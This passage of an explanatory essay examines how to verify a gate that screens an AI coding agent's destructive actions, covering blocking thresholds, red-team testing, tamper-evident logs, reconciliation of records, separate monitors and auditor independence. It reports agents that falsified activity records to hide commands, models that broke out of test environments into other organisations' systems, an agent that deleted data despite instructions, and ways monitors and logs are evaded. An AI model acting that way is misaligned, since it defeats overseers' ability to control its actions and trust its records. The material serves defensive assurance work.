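Moving from the looser threshold to the current one stops four more unauthorised changes but adds 16 wrongful blocks, or four for each change stopped. The next tightening stops only one more change and adds 78 wrongful blocks, so it is worth making if a miss does more than 78 times as much harm as a wrongful block. If a wrongful block wastes ten minutes, 78 of them waste 13 hours. That is less harm than losing a database permanently, but more than losing one that someone can restore in an afternoon. The right threshold therefore depends on whether the company has already made deletions reversible.

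Anthropic published figures for this trade-off. Its check has a fast first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, and a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the first one blocked. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That last figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. Moving a threshold does little to reduce such errors, because the gate needs better information about what the user authorised.

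The company could also use two thresholds and send requests that score between them to a person. With the looser and stricter thresholds in the table, 99 requests would fall between, about one a day, and five of them would be unauthorised. With a perfect reviewer, the company would have one miss and four wrongful blocks, better than any row in the table. A reviewer who caught only 13.6% of the bad requests, like Anthropic's testers, would probably stop at most one of the five, leaving the company little better off than with the looser threshold. A reviewer who sees one request a day should give it more attention than one who sees fifty in an hour, but the company would need to test its reviewers as well as its gate.

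### How many tests are enough

One quarter's requests give only a rough idea of how good the gate is. With 2 misses out of 40, the true miss rate could be from about 1% to 17%. The company can learn more by testing the gate with deliberate unauthorised requests on a copy of the system, where a miss destroys nothing.

A simple rule gives the number of tests it needs. If the gate misses a fraction *p* of unauthorised requests, and the tests are independent, the chance that it catches all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, who were interested in the side effects of new treatments, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*. The result is the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence:

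*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is approximately 3/*n*

If the gate catches all of 300 planted requests, its miss rate is probably below 1%, by an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Supporting a claim of 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests with no misses, and a claim of one in a million would take about three million. A single miss in 300 tests raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

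At a miss rate of 5%, the gate in the worked example would miss about 15 of 300 planted requests, which is far from a clean record. The tests would still be useful because they would narrow the plausible range for the miss rate from 1–17% to about 3–8% and give the engineers about 15 failures to study instead of two.

All of this assumes that the tests resemble real attempts. Three hundred rewordings of the same request are closer to one test than to 300. Artificial tests can also be too easy. Anthropic's full check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, about a third of its miss rate on the 52 real cases, although the real cases also included other kinds of action. Artificial tests can also be harder than real attempts. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks to find weaknesses in the check, and Anthropic warns against treating the resulting 7% miss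 rate as the rate on real traffic.

Who writes the tests also matters, because an engineer who built the gate will tend to think of the attacks it already stops. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, and after Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tested it again on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Without these hidden attacks, nobody could have known whether Anthropic had fixed the weakness or only blocked the examples it was shown. The improved check caught about half of the hidden attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

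Anderson's panel was sceptical of this approach. It held that a system's security remains unknown after a team of experts tries and fails to break in, because the result depends on the team's skill. The rule of three does not resolve this objection, since it covers only the kinds of attempt that someone thought to include. For other kinds, people have to be able to understand the gate, which is another reason to keep it simple.

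### Speed, secrecy and daily changes

The gate has to be fast because the agent waits for its answer. Anthropic's check saves time by skipping actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and by reasoning at length only about actions that its first stage has blocked. *AgentBouncer* stores its decisions so that it can reuse them. Third-party assurance doesn't need this speed. If a customer reads a report once a quarter, the evidence for it can take days to prepare.

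The developer may also want to keep its detection rules secret, because someone who knows exactly what raises a risk score can word a request to stay below the threshold. When Anthropic's check blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which helps an honest agent find a safer route but would also help an attacker. Secrecy should not be the main defence, though. A rule such as "this agent cannot delete backups" is just as strong when everyone knows it, and Anthropic lets any user print the default rules of its check.

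Finally, the developer needs to be free to change the gate without waiting for an outside examiner, so that engineers can block a new trick the day they discover it. Quick changes are risky, as Google's outage showed, and Google now plans to release such updates gradually. They also make test results out of date. When Anthropic commissioned a comparison of its agent with OpenAI's, it added a footnote saying that OpenAI had released a new version the week before, which could change the results.

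## Recording evidence that an outsider can check

People who doubt the company's word, such as sceptical customers, need to be able to trust the gate's log. They would want to know whether anyone has altered it, whether it leaves anything out, and whether its entries are true. Cryptography can work well for detecting alteration, but it does little to show that the log is complete or that its entries are true.

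### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log lets people detect any later change to its entries but doesn't prevent changes. It relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). The same data always gives the same hash, the slightest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

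The company first chains the entries by storing in each new entry the hash of the one before it. If an engineer changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy stored in entry 501. Correcting entry 501 breaks the match with entry 502, so the engineer has to rewrite every later entry as well.

A hash chain is slow to check. If a log has 200,000 entries, one for each tool call in the quarter, then to prove that an early entry belongs to the log, the company would have to supply at least one hash for each later entry, up to 6.4 megabytes. *Right to History* (2026), a design for recording an AI agent's actions, uses a hash tree for this reason.

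To build a hash tree, the company hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash, the root, remains. With 200,000 entries, the first round leaves 100,000 hashes, the second leaves 50,000, and the 18th leaves only the root. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) gives the number of rounds for *N* entries as log₂ *N*, rounded up, and log₂ 200,000 is about 17.6.

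A customer who wants to check an entry hashes it, combines the result with the neighbouring hash, and repeats this up the tree. If the final result matches the root, the entry is in the log. The proof contains at most one neighbouring hash for each round, so it has at most 18 hashes, or 18 × 32 = 576 bytes. Doubling the length of the log would add only one hash. The customer doesn't have to see any other entries, which matters because many concern other customers' software.

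The chain and the tree offer little protection while only the company holds the log and its hashes. An engineer could change entry 500, recalculate all the later hashes and produce a log that passes every check. The company therefore has to publish the root where it can't alter it, for example by sending it to customers or an independent timestamping service.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested what each layer contributes by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and counting how often their software detected the tampering.

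| Tampering | Chain only | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and published root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reordering entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Creating a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. A second version of the log is internally consistent, so an outsider can detect it only by comparing it with a published root.

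The recorder took only about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Each quarter, the fictional company would need less than ten seconds of processing and about 100 megabytes of storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They accept that a timestamping service may be simpler if the parties can agree on one in advance.

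Entries remain exposed until the company publishes the next root. Crosby and Wallach (2009) proposed a faster kind of tree-based log in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, but they promise protection only for events that occur before the logger turns dishonest. If the fictional company published a root every hour, someone who took over its recorder could rewrite about 90 tool calls. The company also can't add the protection afterwards. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that signing a finished record shows only that nobody has changed it since it was signed.

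A dishonest company could still publish one root to its customers and another to its auditor. *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based transparency tools, lists showing everyone the same information as a property such a log needs. Independent witnesses can enforce this by signing each new root after checking a short proof that the company has only added entries to the log. If customers accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed, the company cannot maintain two histories unless witnesses help it or fail to check. The witnesses need only hashes, so they learn nothing about the customers' software.

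### What hardware attestation adds

Customers may also want to know which program wrote the log. Hardware attestation is a signed statement from a chip about which software it is running. In a typical design, the chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a built-in key. The customer then compares that hash with the hash of a published version of the gate. A match is good evidence that the company did not load a version with the logging removed.

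Bindschaedler and colleagues regard attestation as future work for their recorder. At present, an outsider has to trust that the operator left the recorder switched on. Attestation would let the outsider check some of what they now take on trust, although someone with a stolen signing key could still defeat it.

Attestation doesn't show that the software is adequate, since the chip will also attest to a gate with a missing rule. It also doesn't show that every request reaches the gate. The agent at PocketOS sent its command straight to the hosting company, and an attested gate on the agent's own machine could have run the right software throughout without receiving that command. To close that route, the gate would have to be the only holder of a credential that the target systems accept for deletions. Attestation would then show customers that the program holding this credential was the published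 one.

The customer also has to trust the chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, consider how countries might use chips to verify agreements about AI. They expect existing commercial designs to fall short, partly because manufacturers rush new chips to market and buyers can't easily judge their security. They suggest international oversight of production, including close examination of perhaps one in a thousand finished devices. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63% chance of sampling at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000. Few customers of a coding agent need to worry about a government tampering with chips, so commercial hardware may be good enough for them.

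### Unaltered, complete and true

A log is unaltered if it hasn't changed since it was written, complete if it has an entry for every event it is supposed to cover, and true if each entry describes what happened. A log can have one of these properties without the others.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated this with a harness, the program that runs an AI model's tool calls and usually also writes the log. They added a hash chain to the log and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain check because they had not been altered after the harness wrote them.

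Records can also be incomplete by accident. When a model requests several tool calls in one reply, a widely used harness called SWE-agent rejects the reply and saves no record of either the reply or the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, this problem and a similar one left gaps in 19 records, and nothing in those records showed that anything was missing.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues made one change in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to identify the altered ones. The AI model that was best at this flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

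A log entry can be untrue even when the event it describes left a real trace. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a fictional firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat interface, but the server that issues permissions has no record of issuing one. The confirmation shows only that the agent's own interface logged a click under someone's account. Zhao cites a draft internet standard under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

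The fictional company has the same difficulty with the label "authorised" in the gate's log. To check the label, someone has to compare it with a record that the agent cannot write, such as the customer's own list of approved work. Even a genuine approval does not show that the person understood the request. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for certain uses and August 2028 for certain products. As Zhao observes, it does not specify which records would prove or disprove a particular claim. A developer could therefore keep the required logs and still be unable to show that its gate works.

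### Reconciling two records

To test whether a log is complete, someone has to compare it with a record from another source. Auditors do this when they ask a company's bank or suppliers to confirm what is in its accounts. The natural source for checking the gate's log is the target systems (the databases, file stores and hosting services where the agent's changes take effect), many of which keep their own logs.

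Suppose the gate attaches a serial number to each change it approves, and the target systems record that number. At the end of the quarter, the gate's log lists 1,942 approved changes, while the target systems' logs list 1,945 destructive changes from the agent's account. The company matches the entries in the two sets of logs one by one.

| Where the change appears | Number |
|---|---|
| In the gate's log and the target systems' logs | 1,942 |
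| Only in the target systems' logs | 3 |
| Only in the gate's log | 0 |

The three extra changes have no serial number because they never passed through the gate. The agent may have run a script that the gate didn't inspect, or found a credential in a file.

No study of the gate's log could have found the three extra changes. Zhao proves a general version of this point by comparing two possible histories. In this case, the histories would be the quarter with the extra changes and the same quarter without them. The gate's log would contain the same 2,000 requests, hashes and root in both, so any test that used only this log would give the same answer for both.

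The company has to match individual changes because bypasses and failed changes can offset each other in the totals. If five changes had bypassed the gate and two approved ones had failed to take effect, the totals would still have been 1,942 and 1,945. With three of each, the totals would have agreed. The company also has to investigate any entry that appears only in the gate's log, since the change may have failed or someone may have invented the entry.

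The three changes mean the company can no longer tell its customers that every destructive change passes through the gate, because a single confirmed exception disproves that claim. If all three were unauthorised, five unauthorised changes took effect in the quarter instead of two. The gate would still have blocked 95% of the unauthorised requests it received, but the company would have stopped only 38 of 43 unauthorised attempts, or 88%.

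A mismatch between records doesn't always show what the agent did. In another of Zhao's examples, an agent's signed log lists three emails while the mail gateway shows four. A person may have used the same account, so nobody can say whether the agent sent the fourth. Zhao calls the matter undecidable and names the record that would have resolved it. The fictional company can avoid this problem by giving the agent an account that nobody else uses.

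Reconciliation would not reveal the two unauthorised changes that the gate wrongly approved, because both sets of logs list them as ordinary approved changes. It would also miss damage to a system whose log nobody collected, or whose log the agent could edit.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the services an agent uses should produce the second record. Each service would sign a receipt for what the agent asked it to do, encrypt it so only the agent's owner could read it, and add it to a public log with independent witnesses. The company running the agent could not forge these receipts. But a service could collude with that company, and proof that one receipt is in the log doesn't show that the owner has received them all. Figuera also concedes that services currently have no reason to take part.

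### A gate that writes its own record

The company has to decide whether the gate or a separate program should write the record. Using the gate is simpler because it already receives each request and makes the decision. Nian and colleagues favour this approach and regard blocking harmful actions as one of the main ways to produce good evidence.

They base their case partly on Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis extracts the text from the call, scans it for signs of danger and applies the company's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person, and writes a signed entry in a hash-chained log. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than about 23 milliseconds, including the round trip to the checking program. By comparison, an AI model can take 30 seconds to produce a single response.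 At 8.3 milliseconds each, checking all 200,000 of the fictional company's tool calls would add about 28 minutes of delay over the quarter.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. By the rule of three, zero misses in 48 tests is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. The speed test is convincing, but Nian and colleagues did not use these records to conduct a full audit of a working system.

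They also report 617 security findings from an automated scan of six open-source agent projects, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the AI model without checking it. If a tool will run whatever text the model supplies, its records are hard to trust too. But the scan did not examine the records. The total may also include many false alarms. When a later version of the scanner examined OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, an automatic review dismissed 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives.

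A third set of tests measured how much an auditor could recover without logs. The method, from *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the right keys can tell which agent wrote which part of a document. In groups of four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the text. In a harder test, after the researchers removed everything that identified the agents, its success rate was 22% to 24%, while other methods reached at most 4%.

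This could help establish which of several agents drafted a harmful message, if the developer had set up the patterns beforehand. It would be no use after a deletion that left no text. Nian and colleagues accept that later analysis cannot restore a detail that nobody recorded and that left no other trace. They built all the tools behind these three results, and say that independent replication would strengthen their case.

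### A separate recorder

Lu and Bengio propose recording an agent's activity with a silent monitor outside the agent's reach. The monitor receives a one-way copy of the agent's actions, tool calls and network activity. It cannot question the agent, change the agent's inputs or intervene, and it stores nothing where the agent could read it. It reports by a separate path to an independent person or control system.

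The aim is to prevent an agent from noticing the monitor and changing its behaviour. Agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of those examined had tried this on a small scale. A record copied directly from network traffic would be harder to falsify in this way than one that relied on the agent's account of its commands.

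Lu and Bengio describe an architecture without testing it, but Dai and colleagues tested something similar. They kept a second ledger, outside the harness, of the harness's messages to the AI model and its actions on the computer. A program then checked the ledger and the harness's own record against each other. With rules fixed in advance, it detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. On a separate set of records in five formats, it detected 109 of 115 alterations. The gain came from the mechanical comparison, since simply giving AI models the ledger to read barely changed how often they could identify what had gone wrong in a run.

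Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks already in use and found that only the harness wrote the record in each one. Most developers probably rely on a single record because their software came that way, without having considered the alternative.

### Cost, shared failures and secrecy

The combined design costs less because the company runs one program and stores one set of entries. A separate recorder has to copy and store all the traffic, and someone has to maintain it and investigate mismatches. The recorder need not slow the agent, because the agent never waits for its reply. But if the recorder falls behind, it may lose entries without anyone noticing. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) raises the question of whether a record stays complete under real load. A recorder on a one-way feed cannot hold back a change until it has saved the entry, as a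 gate that writes its own log can. Numbering the events would at least let the recorder detect gaps.

The separate design is better at avoiding shared failures. Suppose the gate's log and the recorder each miss one tool call in a thousand, or 200 in the quarter. If the failures are independent, only about one call in a million will be missing from both, so the company will probably have none in a given quarter. If one fault causes both failures, all 200 could be missing from both. The recorder should therefore take its copy from a different point in the system and run under different administrators. A recorder that copied the gate's output would have missed the same three changes as the gate.

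The gate's log may contain risk scores and reasons for refusal that the company wants to keep from attackers. A separate recorder can store the agent's actions but not the gate's rules, so the company can show its records to an examiner more freely. However, the recorder also holds a second copy of customers' code, and perhaps of their passwords, which makes it a target.

The *Agent Flight Recorder* design reduces this risk by keeping only hashes and basic details in the log and storing the full content elsewhere, encrypted with a different key for each event. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys. However, tool names and times remain readable, and a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read everything in it.

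For the fictional company, the most economical choice is probably to have the gate write a tamper-evident log and reconcile it with the target systems' existing logs. Reconciliation can't verify the 58 refused requests, because they never reached a target system, so the company could invent refusals to make the gate look more useful. A recorder placed between the agent and the gate would expose invented refusals. It would also provide evidence about target systems that keep no reliable logs. Whether the recorder justifies the expense depends on how much harm the agent could do and how little the customers trust the company.

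### Evidence the agent must not write

Neither design works if the agent can write or change the evidence about itself. In their August paper, Barrett and colleagues apply this rule in a draft safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for its robots. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. One branch of RobotCorp's case covers the agent's part in producing that evidence.

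Under this branch, anything the agent writes while coding, including tests, comments and descriptions of its changes, doesn't count as evidence unless someone establishes the same point independently. RobotCorp would keep a register of these items, with the independent check for each. This is hard because the agent's tests are useful evidence about the code but are also the agent's own work. Its description of a change can also influence human reviewers, even if they don't see its full explanation at first.

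The agent must also not have written or modified the tools that produce the evidence, such as the programs that test its code. RobotCorp relies on several tools with different weaknesses, so that one will catch what another misses. If the agent helped to build them, they might all have the same weaknesses. The output of any tool the agent did help to build does not count towards the required variety, and RobotCorp must get the missing evidence from a tool that the agent did not influence. A company that uses agents for most of its programming may find this expensive, but it can limit the rule to the tools that test or monitor the agent.

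Finally, the agent must have no access to the safety case or to the process for reviewing it and making the decision, because it might otherwise leave out a hazard or overstate the strength of a result. The draft requires RobotCorp to enforce and monitor this exclusion. According to the draft, however, the exclusion exists only as a policy for now, so a breach could go undetected. RobotCorp has not yet gathered the evidence for any of these claims.

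The gate's log can include any explanation the fictional coding agent gives for wanting to delete something, recorded as the agent's own statement, but someone else must apply the label "authorised". The company should also remove the agent's permission to edit the log, the labels and the gate's tests, since an instruction not to edit them would be no more binding than the one at PocketOS.

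## Deciding who owns the control, the evidence and the judgement

Once the agent can no longer touch the log, the labels or the tests, the company still has to decide which people can. If the engineer who owns the gate also keeps its log, labels the requests and writes the report to customers, one person's mistake or temptation can compromise the control, the evidence about it and the judgement of whether that evidence is good enough.

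### The Three Lines Model

Many large companies divide such work using the Institute of Internal Auditors' (IIA's) Three Lines Model. The lines were originally called "lines of defense". Journal of Accountancy's *3 lines of defense model for risk management gets major update* lists these as management control, the monitoring of risks and controls, and independent assurance through internal audit. The IIA revised the model in 2020 and again in July 2026.

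*The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the current model. In the first line, managers and their staff do the work and run the controls on it. In the second, risk specialists advise those managers, monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal audit, the third line, examines how well the company manages its risks. It reports to the board so that executives cannot easily suppress bad news.

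At the fictional company, the engineers who run the gate would be the first line, and a risk team that reviews refusals and questions the threshold would be the second. An internal auditor would then check whether both groups had done what they said.

Internal auditors may give advice, but they may not make management's decisions. *New lines*, from the Chartered IIA, the British branch of the profession, says auditors cannot be independent of management while taking on management's responsibilities. An auditor can tell the engineers that the gate's threshold looks too loose, but an auditor who sets the threshold becomes responsible for that part of the control, and someone else has to audit it. The IIA's *Statements of Position* allows the head of internal audit to take on second-line work only with safeguards for the audit team's independence.

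The three lines model was designed to inform a company's board and senior managers. It gives limited assurance to a customer who suspects that the whole company is not being fully truthful, because the company employs the people in all three lines.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds an outsider. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, and Mascellino sets out its four layers:

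1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) during training and use. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
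4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people who run the controls, hears from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that someone fixes what they find.

The clause on hacking followed a series of incidents. Anthropic, for example, had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

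The accord has one internal team where the Three Lines Model has two. If that team helps the engineers choose thresholds and repair faults, it is doing second-line work and cannot credibly audit the result. If it stays out of that work, the accord gives nobody the job of challenging the engineers from day to day. A company can solve this by splitting the team, but the accord does not call for the split.

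Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as deliberately light-touch. Trump called it "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

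### The deadlines and what they leave open

The accord had no deadlines until officials met the companies on 3 December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House statement that followed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

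Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time and still have no findings a year later.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies need to hire their auditors a month before the standards they will be audited against are due. These are the companies' own internal standards, so a company could set weak ones, meet them and receive a favourable report.

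The White House statement also describes the auditor's job differently from the accord. Under the accord, the external auditor assesses whether the controls work. In December the companies agreed to form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model is a detective control. An outside firm that watched a model every day and raised the alarm would be helping to run the company's defences, and the company would need a different firm to assess those defences. The phrase may be loose drafting, but a company writing a contract with its auditor will have to choose one meaning.

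The reports go to the board committee. As Mascellino describes them, none of the four layers gives anything to customers or the public. Under the accord, the companies could learn more about their own controls while outsiders learn little.

### Who counts as independent

Desai's main complaint in *Schellman CEO* (2026) is that the accord calls for independent assessments without stating who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, so stricter rules about who may do the work would probably bring it business. This is a reason to be careful with her remedies, but her description of the gap is easier to accept because anyone can check the accord for the missing definitions.

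Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before starting an assessment, work to defined criteria, explain their methods, submit to independent quality review and, where appropriate, be accredited. She distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither background qualifies someone to assess everything about an AI system. One attempt to combine the two kinds of expertise pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes technical tests of agents.

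Even a well-qualified and independent assessor can mislead if the client chooses what to examine. Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. A law can also set the scope. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), describes New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI tools used in hiring, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. CDT warns that a poorly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

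### Why a designer should not assess its own design

Suppose the fictional company pays a consultancy to design the gate, and a year later asks the same consultancy to assess it. The consultancy has an obvious motive to play down serious faults, since any it reports will be its own. It may also hope to sell the company more design work.

Even if the consultancy were perfectly honest, it would still have blind spots. It designed the gate to inspect commands and did not consider that a script could delete files without passing through the gate. When it tests the gate, it will draw up a list of commands, so it would again miss the three changes that bypassed the gate in the worked example.

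As with the gate's log and a separate recorder, a second check adds most when it fails independently of the first. If the designer and a separate assessor each independently overlook one serious flaw in five, only one in 25 escapes both. If the designer instead checks its own work again and overlooks the same flaws, one in five still gets through, and the company has paid for a second examination that adds little.

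Two separate firms can also share blind spots if their staff trained in the same place or use the same testing software. Hiring a different firm makes the assessor less likely to miss the same problems as the designer, but the company should also ask the assessor how its methods differ from the designer's.

### An experiment with auditors' pay

The consultancy is an extreme case, because most assessors did not design what they assess. But the company being examined chooses and pays nearly all of them. It is hard to tell whether this matters in practice, because honest and dishonest reports look alike. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) presents a way to measure it.

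The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in its air and water. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to have relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years running, and allowed the regulator to strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

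Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. About half, chosen at random, had a new system, and the rest kept the existing one.

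| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | None that auditors knew about | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

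Staff from independent engineering colleges did the repeat checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Late in the second year they also made surprise checks at plants under the existing system, which let Duflo and colleagues compare the two systems. Under the existing system, the false readings tended to be just below the legal limit, where they would attract less attention than suspiciously low ones.

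The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two systems. The improvement therefore did not come from attracting more honest firms. The same firms reported more truthfully when the plant no longer chose or paid them and someone might repeat their measurements.

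About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, including cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report.

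Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed, although they have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, whatever the repeat checks found. Without the repeat checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

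Gujarat already had remedies like those Desai proposes, including qualifications, certification and limits on how long a firm could keep a client, but more than a quarter of readings were still falsely reported as compliant. Of her proposals, independent quality review is closest to what the experiment added. The others may be necessary, but Gujarat's experience suggests they do little while the client still chooses the auditor and nobody repeats the work.

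### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, though the conflict of interest does exist elsewhere. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Whether the remedy would work for AI depends partly on whether a second assessor can repeat the first one's measurements. This is comparatively easy with pollution, because two honest technicians who visit the same chimney ten days apart with the same instruments should get similar readings. Some claims about AI agents can be checked in a similar way. For example, a second assessor could repeat 300 planted requests against the same version of the gate and compare the results. The developer would have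 to keep a copy of each version, since it may have changed the gate between the two visits. But there is no agreed instrument for testing a claim that a model has no harmful goals, so a disagreement between two assessors would not show that either was dishonest.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors and companies to vary the pairings. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of plants. If only two or three firms can examine a frontier model, random assignment will keep producing the same pairs. Six companies signed the accord, so rechecking 20% of them would mean rechecking about one a year.

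Gujarat's auditors also mostly knew how to measure pollution but had no reason to do it properly. Better incentives would not give AI assessors skills that hardly anyone has yet. Gujarat's plants cleaned up because a regulator could punish them, whereas under the accord an auditor can at most tell the board.

The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that choosing and paying one's own auditor can corrupt the results, and weaker evidence about how to prevent this in AI. A company could still adopt some parts of the experiment without a regulator. The fictional company's board could choose the assessor, rather than the people who run the gate. It could fix the fee in advance, at a level that covers the work, and commit to several quarters so that the assessor does not lose the next contract over a bad report. The assessor would still depend on the company for money, but would depend less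 on the goodwill of the people it examines.

The company could also hire a second assessor to repeat a random 20% of the first one's work. Suppose the first assessor labels all 2,000 requests and wrongly passes the two unauthorised changes that the gate allowed. A check of 400 labels has about a 36% chance of including at least one of these errors. If the first assessor made two such errors every quarter, the chance of catching at least one within a year would be about 83%. In Gujarat, auditors knew that 20% of their readings would be rechecked but not which ones, and the company should do the same.

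### What state laws require

US states may supply some of the power that the accord lacks. California's SB 53, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Ziosi et al., 2026), the law lets frontier AI companies design their own ways of managing risk, requires them to disclose the evidence and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. It does not require companies to hire an outside auditor. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, and the Illinois law goes further.

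Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) describes the laws that followed. The coalition is an advocacy group whose staff advised legislators on the Illinois and California measures, so it has reason to present them favourably.

| State and measure | What it does about outside auditors |
|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on the auditor's access, the keeping of records and publication |
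| California, SB 813 | Tells a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for auditors |
| California, AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Orders a study of how to license auditors, which should lead to a bill in early 2027 |

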